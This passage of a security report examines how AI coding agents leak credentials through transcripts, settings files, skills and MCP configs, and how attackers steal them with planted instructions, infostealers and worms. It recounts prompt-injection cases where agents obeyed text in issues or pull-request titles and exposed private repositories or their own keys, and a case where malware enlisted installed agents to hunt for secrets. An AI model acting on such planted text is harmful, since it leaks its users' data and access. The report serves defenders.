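Suppose the ticket server then fails to start, and the developer pastes the whole declaration into the chat and asks Wren to fix it. Wren sends the conversation to the model's provider, which may keep prompts, tool outputs and transcripts. *SlotGuard* (2026) proposes reducing this risk by replacing private values before they leave the machine. Wren also saves the conversation on the developer's computer. Trail of Bits found that Cursor and Windsurf, another AI code editor, stored conversation logs with permissions that let every user of the computer read them. A malicious MCP server could also steal the key from the conversation.

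The key can spread from the conversation into execution logs, generated code, error messages and the agent's memory (notes it keeps for later sessions), according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026). If Wren saves the key in its memory, the key can appear in an unrelated conversation weeks later and be exposed to anyone who can read that conversation.

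The agent may make most of the copies itself. *Soei* (2026) examined 45 sessions from one developer and found text that looked like a credential in 1,326 records, spread over 16 sessions. Only 44 were the developer's own prompts, while 654 were messages from the agent and 628 were inputs it passed to tools. The 208 most reliable matches involved only five different tokens, so an agent can repeat a few secrets many times, though one developer's sessions can't show how common this is. Some agents also display the details of each tool call, so a colleague watching a shared screen might see a key.

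People also paste more into agent sessions than they need to. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) covers 230,935 recorded sessions with agents used for security work. In the typical leak, a user made a short request, such as continuing a failed run, and pasted in a whole file of keys. OpenAI project keys appeared under 112 usernames and Google API keys under 38. The dataset also has many session tokens, but most came from web traffic that users had captured and pasted in, so they may not have been the users' own.

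*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that some published agent sessions contained secrets that the visible chat did not show, so checking the chat before sharing a session may not reveal every secret in it.

### Approved commands in published packages

Wren may test the ticket key by running a command that contains it. If the developer then chooses "don't ask again", the saved rule includes the key. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes how Claude Code writes the exact command to the user's personal settings file for the project.

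The file is in Claude Code's settings folder, inside the project folder. npm doesn't exclude the settings folder by default or warn about it, so a developer who publishes the project as an npm package may publish the file too. Anyone can then download the package and read the key.

Lakera checked about 46,500 new and updated npm packages and found the settings file in 428 of them. Credentials appeared in 33 of those files, or about one in 13. These files came from 30 packages, fewer than one in 1,000 of those checked. They contained GitHub tokens, credentials for messaging bots and, in one case, an npm username and password. Some held tokens for publishing npm packages, the kind that Miasma relied on to spread. Others held only test logins for local accounts. Lakera doesn't report how many of the credentials still worked.

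According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), ordinary secret scanners often miss these keys because the keys sit inside approved commands in a tool's local settings. Lakera advises developers to exclude the settings folder from the package and version control, and to check the list of files before publishing.

### Credentials in 17,022 skills

The developer might also turn the ticket workflow into a skill and share it. To find out how often skills leak credentials, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, took a random sample of 17,022 from the 170,226 on SkillsMP, a public marketplace. They narrowed the sample in four steps:

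1. They searched each skill's instructions and code for common key formats and for words such as "token". This left 8,679 skills.
2. They kept skills whose code passed a credential to a function that prints, saves or transmits data. They also kept skills whose instructions mentioned handling a credential, or contained wording typical of prompt injection or of attempts to trick someone into revealing a key. This left 3,156.
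3. They ran each remaining skill with Claude Code in an isolated container, using fake credentials that they could trace. Each skill had three runs on a normal task and three in which the material it read contained planted instructions. They kept a skill if it showed signs of a leak in at least two normal runs or at least one run with planted text. This left 1,427.
4. Three researchers compared each skill's behaviour with its stated purpose. If a skill sent a key only to the service it was meant to use, they classed it as harmless.

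The researchers confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. They judged 83 of these skills malicious, and SkillsMP has removed them. The other 437 leaked credentials through careless design and accounted for 1,371 of the issues.

| How the 437 careless skills exposed credentials | Issues | Skills |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Printing them in debug messages or other output | 1,007 | 352 |
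| Including them in code, documentation or configuration | 249 | 107 |
| Passing them in command lines, process parameters or web addresses | 110 | 77 |
| Leaving them in temporary files, caches or command history | 5 | 5 |

Some skills appear in more than one row.

Printed output makes up 73.5% of the 1,371 issues because of how agents run scripts. Programmers often print a value to check that their code works, and in an ordinary program that text appears in their own terminal. An agent passes the output of a skill's script to the model, which uses the result to choose its next step. A printed key therefore enters the conversation, where the provider may retain it and planted text can lead the model to reveal it. One Google Workspace skill printed the user's access and refresh tokens, and the researchers confirmed in the sandbox that planted text could extract them.

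A skill that prints a key in its debug output exposes the credentials of whoever runs it, while a skill with a key written into its code exposes its author's credentials to everyone who downloads it. In one web-scraping skill, for example, the author had left their own login cookie in the code, and the skill attached it to every request. Only 107 of the careless skills had credentials written into them, so the total of 520 affected skills is not a count of published keys.

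Chen and colleagues describe 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) as exploitable because they leaked credentials while running. That overstates the danger of printed keys, since an attacker still needs access to the conversation or its logs. For 237 skills, the leak occurred mainly when the agent read planted instructions, so the count also depends on how well the model resisted them and might differ with another agent or a newer model.

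A scanner that checks only code would miss many of the leaks. In 397 of the 520 cases, the researchers had to read the instructions and the code together. In some of these, the instructions told the agent to pass the user's key to a function, which then sent it to an undeclared destination.

Chen and colleagues also found signs of AI-assisted development in the commit messages of about 72% of the cases with credentials in the code. They take this as evidence that coding assistants spread the bad habit of hardcoding credentials. Without the same figure for skills that had no such credentials, we can't tell whether they are right, because AI may have helped write most skills of both kinds.

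The true number of leaking skills on SkillsMP may be higher than the study suggests. Its detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, and it could fail to trace a key after a script copied it into another variable. The sandbox runs may also have missed code that executes only under certain conditions.

In February 2026, Snyk, which sells security tools for developers, scanned all 3,984 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills. It found that 283 of them (7.1%) instructed agents to handle secrets in ways that exposed them in the conversation and logs. This rate isn't directly comparable with the one for SkillsMP, because Snyk used a different method and definition. Waldrep's *283 ClawHub Skills Are Leaking Your Secrets. VirusTotal Can't Fix This* describes one of Snyk's examples, an email skill that has the agent save an API key to memory and give the user inbox links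 containing the key, which exposes it to anyone who receives a link.

### Why copies survive deletion

Suppose Wren's developer publishes the ticket skill with the key still in its script, and another developer makes a fork, an independent copy of the repository under a different owner. When the first developer deletes the key from the original repository, the fork still contains it. The fork's owner may never download the corrected version, and even if they do, the key remains in the fork's history.

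After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with credentials written into a skill, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent forks. Similarly, according to Lakera, deprecating a version of an npm package doesn't delete its files or the copies that other systems have saved. The owner of an exposed key therefore has to replace it as well as delete it.

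Deleting a key from one file is unlikely to remove every copy, even on a single machine. GitGuardian analysed data that a version of the Shai-Hulud worm had collected from 6,943 computers, more than half of which were build machines. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same computer, including editor settings, build outputs and tool caches.

### Working keys in public MCP files

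In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) were valid.

Here "valid" means that the secret worked when GitGuardian tested it. GitGuardian's *Validity checks* says the company's software sends a harmless request to the service that issued the secret. The result is "valid" if the service accepts the secret and "invalid" if the owner has revoked it. Three other results cover secrets whose status is unknown because the check failed, the service or type of secret doesn't allow a check, or the software hasn't run one yet.

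The remaining 21,891 secrets are therefore not all unusable. A password for a database on a company's private network, for example, may work for someone inside the network even though GitGuardian can't reach the database to test it. Conversely, GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid secrets in general have little impact, for instance because they belong to test systems. The check also doesn't show whether anyone has misused a key.

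Google API keys were the most common type of valid secret, at 19.2%, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026). PostgreSQL connection strings came next at 14%, followed by keys for three web-search and data-collection services. The connection strings are probably the most dangerous of these, because each contains everything needed to log in to a database.

The total of 24,008 shows that the problem is large, but not how likely a given file is to contain a secret, because GitGuardian doesn't report how many MCP files it scanned. GitGuardian also filters out text that its software classifies as a placeholder, and accepts that this removes a few real secrets.

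In early 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces belonging to OpenClaw users. One token gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation, and another set of credentials gave full control of the servers running a financial start-up's software.

### What MCP servers ask for

While GitGuardian counted published keys, Skverer of Astrix Security studied the credentials that MCP servers require from their users. He collected 5,205 GitHub repositories that appeared to contain MCP servers, then used a language model to classify each project by whether it was a real server and what kind of credential it needed. The classifications were based on each project's README file, which usually explains how to install the software.

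About 53% of the servers relied on static credentials, meaning long-lived API keys or access tokens that owners rarely replace. Only 8.5% used OAuth. Another 26.4% contained references to credentials whose type the model couldn't identify, so the true shares of static credentials and OAuth could both be higher.

Those percentages probably don't describe all 5,205 repositories, because about 30% were not real servers. Skverer estimates that GitHub holds about 20,000 MCP servers and that his sample covers about 19% of them, which would be about 3,800. The sample also favoured popular projects.

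The model read only descriptions, not code, and Skverer doesn't report checking a sample of its answers by hand. He says it struggled to tell how servers store credentials. Astrix also sells a product for managing agents' credentials and released a free tool with the study. Still, the gap between 53% and 8.5% is wide enough that moderate errors wouldn't change the conclusion that static keys were far more common than OAuth in October 2025.

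A server can rely on a static key without leaking it. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, and the user decides how to set those. A careful user can fetch the key from a secret manager, while another may follow the guide and type it into the settings file.

### Key-like text on Moltbook

Agents can also publish secrets themselves. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, and people can post there only through an agent. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from nine days of activity and found 572 pieces of text that matched the format of an API key, posted by 101 agents. At least one had the format of an Anthropic key.

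These are pattern matches, and the researchers don't report testing whether any were working keys. A model can easily invent a realistic key as an example. The researchers also don't say how many of the 572 matches were distinct. Repetition may have raised the number considerably, since about half of all comments on Moltbook were exact duplicates.

The study's larger total of 25,376 "potential security issues" is even weaker evidence of leaks. It includes 6,128 references to system prompts or the files that hold them, and one agent produced 8,118 of the matches.

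Any real key among the 572 was visible to every agent and person reading the site. Deleting the post would not have removed the key everywhere, because the archive the researchers used has daily copies that anyone can download.

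## Theft of agent credentials by injected instructions, malware and worms

Attackers also steal agents' credentials in three main ways. They plant text that makes an agent reveal its credentials or use them on the attacker's behalf. They run an infostealer on a developer's machine to collect the agent's files. They also release worms, which steal the credentials developers use to publish software and then use them to publish more copies of themselves.

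| Route | What the attacker needs at the start | The agent's part in the theft |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Planted text | A place to write something the agent will read | Carries out the theft with its own access |
| Infostealer | A program running under the victim's account | Usually none, since the malware copies the agent's files |
| Worm | A package or repository that other people use | Sometimes searches for secrets or restarts the worm |

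### The GitHub MCP case

*GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs in May 2025, shows how an attacker could read someone's private repositories without obtaining a password or token. The victim uses Anthropic's Claude Desktop app with GitHub's official MCP server, and owns one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue in the public repository, so the attacker files one containing instructions for an agent.

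The issue has no effect until the owner asks the agent to look through the open issues. The agent then fetches the planted text, follows its instructions to read the private repositories, and writes what it found into a pull request on the public repository. In the demonstration, which used test repositories and Claude 4 Opus, the pull request revealed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America, and their salary.

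The agent used the token on the attacker's behalf. The attacker never obtained it, and GitHub received only valid requests from the right account. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* attributes the leak to a combination of three conditions, all of which GitHub's server met by itself: the agent has access to private data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out.

Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) compares five incidents and traces this one to a single token that covered every repository the user could reach. A token limited to the public repository would have kept the agent from reading private ones, but the owner would then need other tokens for other projects. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to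 one repository per session and enforcing that limit outside the model.

The products' built-in checks offer less protection. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to allow every call and then stop watching. In August 2025, GitHub began checking its MCP server's tool calls for secrets when they involve public repositories, according to GitHub (2025). That check could stop an agent from publishing an API key, but secret scanners don't detect private information such as a salary.

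### Comment and Control

The GitHub MCP attack could not proceed until a user asked about the issues. In an automated build system, an agent may start whenever somebody opens a pull request or writes a comment, so the attacker can choose when it runs.

Suppose the payments company publishes one of its tools as open source and has Wren review every pull request. The build job gives Wren a key for the model and a token for the repository. A stranger opens a pull request with instructions in its title. The job starts automatically, and Wren reads the title as part of its task. If the model follows the instructions, Wren looks up its own key and includes it in the review, which the stranger then reads on the project's public page.

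Security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, demonstrated attacks of this kind against three products. Guan published the details on 15 April 2026 under the name "Comment and Control", a play on the command-and-control servers that attackers use to direct malware. GitHub takes the place of such a server in these attacks, as Guan explains in a post reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026). The table is based on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

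| Product | Planted text | Vendor's response | Reward |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Rated it critical and blocked one tool | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Comments on an issue | Added warnings to the system prompt | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Called it a known architectural limitation | $500 |

The attack on Copilot worked only if the victim assigned the issue to the agent. It also had to get past three protections that GitHub applies while the agent runs, including a network firewall. The firewall didn't stop the theft because the secret left through GitHub, which the agent must be able to reach.

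None of these responses removed the cause. Google added warnings but left the Gemini agent with the same tools. Guan believes the attack on Anthropic's product would still work with different wording, though he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix. He argues that a code-review agent should have only the tools a review requires.

Whether a project that runs an agent this way is exposed depends on which event starts the job. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* points out that GitHub's build system, by default, withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks. But an agent needs a key to reach its model, so a maintainer who wants it to review strangers' work has a reason to choose an event that does supply secrets.

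An attacker who has a leaked key no longer needs the agent. In the GitHub MCP attack, the attacker could use the victim's access only through the agent, and only while the agent followed the planted text. Narrowing a token's scope limits the damage in both cases, but only keeping the key out of the agent's reach prevents this kind of leak. Lee and colleagues had already shown in 2025 that a coding agent could be led to reveal an API key it had read from a file.

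### The OpenClaw theft

An infostealer copies whatever matches its list of targets, without having to persuade a model. It packs the results into an archive, which criminals call a log, and sends the log to its operator.

In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that analyses such logs, reported one containing a victim's OpenClaw configuration. The thief obtained the gateway token, which OpenClaw's one-click flaw had also exposed, and a private key that identifies the victim's device to other parts of OpenClaw. The log also included the files that define the agent's character and store its memories of the user.

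An attacker could use the token to control the agent remotely if its gateway accepted outside connections. The private key might let the attacker pass trusted-device checks. Hudson Rock describes these as possible uses and doesn't report that anyone tried them.

The malware searched the disk for certain file types and folder names, and had no component designed for OpenClaw. Alon Gal, Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News (2026) that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an infostealer active since 2018. Hudson Rock calls the capture inadvertent, but it also gives OpenClaw's own folder as an example of the names the malware looked for, so somebody may already have added that folder to the malware's search list.

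Hudson Rock had warned of such thefts on 26 January in *ClawdBot* (2026), which uses the agent's former name. The company added that an attacker who can also write to the memory files could plant false facts in them, for example to make the agent trust a malicious site. After the February case, it predicted that malware developers would write modules specifically for agents.

In May, *Fake Claude Code, Real Malware* (Vincent and Rousseau, 2026) described an infostealer built to take API keys from the coding assistants Cline and Continue. Vincent and Rousseau, who work for the AI security company Straiker, call it the first of its kind.

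### Gen Digital's telemetry

In *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, Rubín of Gen Digital, the company behind Norton and Avast antivirus, examined the collection rules of recent infostealers and found coding agents listed as targets alongside browsers and cryptocurrency wallets.

Gen detected two of these families, Amatera and Remus, among tens of thousands of protected Windows users over three months. Amatera collects data from Cline and Continue, and Remus from Claude, Cursor and OpenCode. A third, CallbackBeaver, added Cursor and Claude to its targets, and Gen saw more than 5,000 samples of it in 30 days. On macOS, Djinn Stealer targets six agents, including Codex and Gemini. According to Rubín, agent data was appearing in the rules of another infostealer almost every day.

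These numbers describe attempts, and they don't show how many of the affected users had an agent installed or how many lost a credential. Gen counted detections, which usually means its software recognised the malware, and the figures for Amatera and Remus may overlap. A sample is one version of a malicious file, and an operator can produce thousands of versions to evade antivirus products, so 5,000 samples could mean many victims or few.

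Agent-collecting malware is still a small part of infostealer activity. Its count is in the tens of thousands, while Gen recorded infostealers of all kinds among more than 3.3 million protected users in the first half of 2026. The two counts cover different periods, so they don't give an exact share.

Rubín sorts the stolen material into access and context. Access means login tokens and any reusable secrets in MCP declarations, which may open databases, ticket systems or cloud accounts. Context means prompts, transcripts and project records, which can reveal the code's structure, known weaknesses and the people involved. For a company with an unpatented invention, stolen transcripts could do more harm than stolen credentials.

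### Aoki and Aokigahara

*New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) summarises Symantec's 15 October report on Aoki, an infostealer that appeared earlier in 2026. Aoki at first took data from browsers, password managers and cryptocurrency wallets. Newer versions also take Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials and the API keys, tokens and session files of Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini, GitHub Copilot, JetBrains AI Assistant and Kiro.

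Symantec doesn't know who operates Aoki and found no link to any existing malware family. The wallets on Aoki's target list suggest that the operators want money. Symantec also infers from Aoki's development that criminals now value AI credentials as highly as payment cards, but one infostealer's target list is weak evidence for that. Adding a target takes very little effort, so a target's presence on the list shows that the operators expect some return from it, but not how much.

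Eight days later, the French technology site Clubic reported that Check Point had discovered an infostealer with a very similar name, Aokigahara, after a forest in Japan (Boero, 2026, *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s'intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude*). It targets accounts and sessions for Claude, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, along with cloud access and developers' secrets.

Aoki and Aokigahara may well be the same malware, since the names, dates and targets fit, but this is unconfirmed. The overlap in targets is weak evidence because so many infostealers now collect from the same few agents. Shared code or servers would settle the question. Until a researcher reports either, defenders should look for the indicators that both companies published and avoid counting the two reports as independent signs of a trend.

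### Adding an agent to the collection list

Many infostealers separate the program that copies files from the list of files to copy. Rubín explains that the operator keeps the list on a server and the malware fetches it. The list can specify folders, file names and types, search depth, and maximum file size.

Malware that downloads its list of target files can start stealing a new AI agent's credentials without its operator rebuilding it or infecting anyone again. Suppose such malware infects a developer's laptop in spring, and an agent called Wren becomes popular in the autumn. The malware's operator installs Wren, finds the file where it keeps the user's login, and adds that file to the list. The next time the malware on the laptop fetches the list, it copies Wren's login file too.

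According to Hudson Rock, operators of the Vidar malware can update their target lists through social media profile pages that the malware reads.

The method is limited because, as Rubín notes, some infostealers can't update their target lists remotely and some targets need extra code to interpret or decrypt the data. An agent that keeps its login in the operating system's protected storage is harder to add to these lists than one that uses a plain text file. But an agent missing from today's lists isn't necessarily safe, as it may just have too few users to interest criminals yet.

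### Familiar ways of infecting a machine

Rubín stresses that the theft involves no new way to compromise a device and no flaw in an agent. The infostealer is already running when it copies the agent's files. Victims install it by running pirated software or unofficial installers, or by following instructions on fake error pages and CAPTCHAs to paste in a command.

Criminals have adapted old techniques to target developers by impersonating AI and coding products. Straiker traced imitations of Claude Code, JetBrains products and Google's NotebookLM to 88 domains. EclecticIQ's *SEO poisoning campaign leverages Gemini and Claude Code impersonation to deliver infostealer* (2026) describes a campaign from March 2026 that pushed fake download pages above the real ones in search results.

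Developers' computers also get infected outside work. In one log that the identity company Okta examined, the victim had downloaded a doctored copy of the game Hearts of Iron IV that contained Remus. If a developer's personal computer also holds work logins, the employer's security on company laptops doesn't protect those logins.

An agent can install the malware itself. In May 2026, the security company Field Effect detected a Cursor agent running commands on a Mac to download and start AMOS, another infostealer. The download came from a domain that analysts had linked to fake troubleshooting guides for Claude Code. Field Effect says such attacks are harder to spot because coding agents normally download scripts and read many files quickly. Developers should check where a repair guide from the web comes from before asking an agent to follow it.

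### How much of the loot comes from AI services

Infostealers mostly take credentials for other services, despite the attention that AI credentials receive. Wiz, a cloud security company, analysed secrets found on infected machines, using data from the threat intelligence service NordStellar. According to IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026), AWS credentials made up 46% of the stolen secrets, Google Cloud credentials 13%, GitHub tokens about 10%, and AI platform credentials, mostly OpenAI API keys, about 5%.

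The infostealers took about nine AWS credentials for every AI platform key. An organisation that secures its agents' model keys but leaves long-lived cloud keys on the same laptops has protected only the type of credential that was stolen less often.

Wiz categorized secrets by the service that issued them, so its 5% figure doesn't measure the share that came from agents' files. An AWS key in an MCP declaration, for example, counts as an AWS key. The data doesn't show how many of the cloud and GitHub credentials were in agent configuration files, so the share from those files could be higher than 5%.

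The data may also lag behind the change that Gen describes. Three established families, Lumma, RedLine and Vidar, caused 85.7% of the incidents. The proportions could shift if newer families such as Remus gain market share.

Okta's study allows a similar check on a smaller scale. Okta examined logs that a criminal vendor released free on Telegram on 2 August 2026, taken from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. It counted the session tokens, which keep a user signed in, and how many were still unexpired on the day of the release.

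| Issuer | Different session tokens | Not yet expired | Machines |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Google, all services | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft, all services | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 |

Okta's conclusion that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens is true only if every Google login counts as one. Google uses the same login for email, documents and its AI services. Anthropic's tokens were on 6.9% of the machines and Cursor's on 0.4%. OpenAI is missing from these figures because it mostly uses encrypted tokens, which Okta counted separately. Okta found 2,937 of these and attributes most of them to OpenAI.

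The session tokens came from browsers, so they are better evidence about AI accounts than about agents' configuration files. API keys are more relevant, and Okta found 24 that still worked, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, or about one for every 245 machines. Vendors give away logs like these to attract subscribers and may keep the most valuable ones to sell, so paying customers might find more working keys.

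### The Nx attack

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. When a developer installed one, a script searched the machine for secrets and uploaded them to a new public repository under the developer's GitHub account.

GitGuardian counted 2,349 credentials from 1,079 systems. Ganesan and others describe these systems as developers' machines, but SecurityWeek reports more exactly that GitGuardian had found 1,079 repositories containing stolen secrets on 27 August. Each repository usually corresponds to one infected system, but some of those systems were build machines. At the attack's peak, almost 1,400 such repositories were public.

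The script used in this attack checked whether Claude, Gemini or Amazon's Q was installed as a command-line agent and, if so, asked it to search for sensitive files. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*, which uses the attackers' name for the operation, compares this to the older practice of abusing trusted programs already on a machine. The script could have read the same files itself, because it and the agent both ran under the victim's account, but using the agent gave the attackers a flexible search that they didn't have to program.

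More than 1,100 of the stolen credentials still worked when GitGuardian examined them. The attackers later used stolen access to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets, about 35 times as many as in the first theft. Many victims of the second theft may never have installed Nx.

### Shai-Hulud's development

Unlike the Nx malware, Shai-Hulud, which appeared the following month, spread by itself. Once a developer installed an infected npm package, the worm collected credentials and used them to publish malicious versions of other packages under the victim's name. Wiz (2026) counts over 100 packages in that first wave. Besides credentials for publishing packages, the malicious packages collected cloud credentials and the contents of environment variables, where agents often keep their keys.

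At this stage the worm depended on long-lived publishing tokens that worked from any machine, which Ganesan sees as the root cause. The obvious remedy is to stop storing such tokens. Package registries make this possible by trusting a particular build job, which proves its identity each time it runs and receives a token that soon expires.

In May 2026, the worm's operators got around this too. Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes how the group, known as TeamPCP, attacked TanStack, a set of widely used JavaScript libraries. TanStack had no publishing token to steal, so the attackers got their own code into its build process, took the running job's proof of identity, and exchanged it for permission to publish all of TanStack's packages. Each infected build could then publish more infected packages.

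A short-lived token will have expired if someone finds it in a file a week later. A short lifetime doesn't help much against an attacker whose code is running inside the job that receives the token, especially if a worm uses the token within seconds.

Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI* reports that the attack produced more than 400 malicious versions of 172 packages in five hours, on npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) puts the total at more than 400 packages, but that is probably the number of versions. The affected packages included some from OpenSearch and Mistral, the French AI company.

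Walton (2026) found in *Mini Shai Hulud* that the malware in this wave looked for AWS and GitHub credentials, among others. It also added hooks to the settings of Claude Code and VS Code so that it would persist after a restart. A developer who deletes the infected package but leaves the hooks in place may start the malware again.

| Stage | Date | How it spread | Use of agents |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
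| Nx attack | August 2025 | Did not copy itself | Asked installed agents to search for secrets |
| First Shai-Hulud | September 2025 | Stolen publishing credentials | None reported |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, TanStack wave | May 2026 | Short-lived tokens from build jobs | Added hooks in order to persist |
| Miasma | June 2026 | Stolen tokens, packages and repositories | Added hooks and rules to others' projects |

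Cloudsmith's *The evolution of Shai-Hulud-style worms* treats Miasma and a wave called Hades as part of the same campaign, which it attributes to TeamPCP. It also describes further changes during 2026, such as tampering with build systems' cached files and hiding start-up scripts inside compiled programs, where scanners that read only a package's source code can miss them.

### How thieves choose their victims

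An infostealer log can contain thousands of cookies and passwords, and an operator may receive logs from thousands of machines. Most infostealers take everything they can and leave the sorting for later. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, notes that infostealers don't distinguish between personal and company accounts.

Criminals now use AI to sort stolen data. BlackFog (2026) examined Bee Stealer, which collects data from Codex and Claude and gives its operators a short profile of each victim, helping them reach the most valuable accounts before the sessions expire or the victim responds. BlackFog found no evidence that the AI reads the documents the malware copies. The profiles seem to rely on stolen browser data, and BlackFog's test machine had so little of it that the profile could identify only the country.

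By November 2026, buyers could do the same. Markovic (2026), in *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners*, reports on a marketplace where buyers can search for victims by job, employer and type of access. If another criminal has already infected one of a company's developers, someone who wants to enter that company can buy the stolen logs instead of infecting a developer themselves.

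### Running up usage and reselling access

The simplest way to profit from a stolen AI key is to use it at the owner's expense, which security companies call LLMjacking.

Okta lists three recent victims: an organisation that faced costs of nearly $1 million, an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits, and a software architect who received a bill for $25,000. These are extreme cases that became public, so they do not indicate what a typical victim pays. Some providers detect the abuse, sign the user out and remove the stored payment card. A spending limit on the key also caps the loss.

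Thieves who don't need the computing power can sell the access. Rubín describes criminals packaging working accounts so that buyers can use a commercial AI service at the victim's expense. Okta found vendors who specialise in session tokens for AI services, and software that extracts those tokens from large collections of logs. These vendors openly advertise that the tokens are stolen, whereas some discount AI services rely on fake sign-ups that break the providers' terms.

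A session token is convenient for the buyer because it represents a login that the victim has already completed. PYMNTS's *Hackers Target Claude Accounts With Malware That Steals Login Sessions* notes about thefts in September 2026 that the thief needs neither the password nor the second factor. Boyton and Sancho write in *From Stealers to Systems* that passwords are losing resale value as more people sign in with passkeys, which have no password to steal. This probably makes tokens and keys more attractive to criminals.

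### Entering repositories and cloud accounts

Symantec compares a stolen AI key to a stolen payment card, except that the key may also give access to the developer's other systems. Whether it does depends on the type of credential. A model API key normally gives access only to the provider's services, but the secrets in an agent's MCP declarations, or a token for its GitHub account, can give access to source code, customer databases and the systems that release software. Any activity there appears under the developer's name.

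Attackers test stolen cloud keys particularly quickly. For five days in May 2026, CyberDesserts ran a decoy that imitated an exposed AI server and contained fake AWS keys. *Compromised in 90 seconds* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports that attackers tested most of the stolen keys in under 90 seconds. The study covered only six operators and a server open to the internet, so it can't show how soon someone tests a key stolen from a laptop's log. But it does show that some thieves have automated this testing, and that an owner who waits for a suspicious charge may be hours too late.

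Once inside, an attacker may find more secrets. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* describes JINX-0163, an extortion gang that targets accounts belonging to software rather than people. An AI agent's own cloud account is one such account. In some cases, a single account with too many permissions helped the gang obtain a complete inventory of an organisation's secrets.

How long a stolen credential remains usable varies greatly by type. Temporary AWS credentials last one to 12 hours, according to IntelFusions, while a saved AWS sign-in can often produce new ones for up to 90 days. A Google Cloud refresh token generally works until an administrator revokes it.

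## Where to store agent secrets

Where an agent keeps a credential largely determines whether an attacker can read and steal it. The secret can be in a plaintext file, an environment variable, the operating system's credential store, or a secrets manager that supplies it at launch. The agent ends up holding the secret in all four cases, whereas a credential broker keeps it from ever reaching the agent.

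### Five places for the ticket key

Wren's developer has replaced the ticket service's leaked API key and has to decide where to keep the new one. Pasting it into the MCP declaration again would leave it as exposed as the old key, because that file is plaintext.

The developer can instead put the key in an environment variable and write only the variable's name in the declaration, making the declaration safe to commit. Many agent frameworks encourage this, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field. But programs normally pass their environment variables to the programs they start, so if planted text leads Wren to run a command, that command may receive the key too. OpenAI's Codex has a setting that limits which variables its commands receive. The variable's value also often comes from a shell startup file, which is plaintext as well.

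An operating system's credential store, such as Keychain on macOS or Credential Manager on Windows, encrypts the key and gives it to programs that request it. This keeps the key out of files that the developer might commit by mistake.

A secrets manager is a separate program or service that stores secrets for a person or team. A launch script fetches the key from it and starts Wren with the key in an environment variable. The key doesn't stay on the disk, but for the rest of the session it is as exposed as any other environment variable. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, Claude Code can fetch its model key from a vault through a helper script, but Claude Desktop and cloud sessions don't run the helper.

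Agents can make this method tiresome. *Every Bash Command Triggered Touch ID* (2026), a developer's account of using Claude Code, describes a shell that fetched keys from a password manager at startup, which required a fingerprint. In an ordinary terminal, the developer does this once and can then work for hours, but Claude Code starts a new shell for each command, so every command triggered a fingerprint request. The developer considers a plaintext file acceptable for local development keys, but not for production credentials.

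With a broker, Wren asks for an action on the ticket service, and the broker makes the request with the key.

The table shows what each of the four attackers can do. "Read" means the attacker can copy the key and use it anywhere, while "use" means they can only have requests made with it. The entries apply when no sandbox interferes and the broker runs outside the developer's account.

| Where the key is | Attacker plants text | Attacker supplies a project or package | Attacker runs code under the user's account | Attacker reads published files |
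| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Plaintext file | Read, if the agent can open the file | Read, once the attacker's code runs | Read | Read, if someone publishes the file |
| Environment variable | Read, if the agent's commands receive it | Read, if the attacker's code receives it | Usually read | Neither |
| Operating-system credential store | Read, if a command can request it without a prompt | Read, unless the store asks the user | Read, unless the store asks the user | Neither |
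| Secrets manager read at launch | As for an environment variable | As for an environment variable | Read, while the agent is running | Neither |
| Credential broker | Use, through the agent | Use, if the attacker's code can reach the broker | Use, if the attacker's code can reach the broker | Neither |

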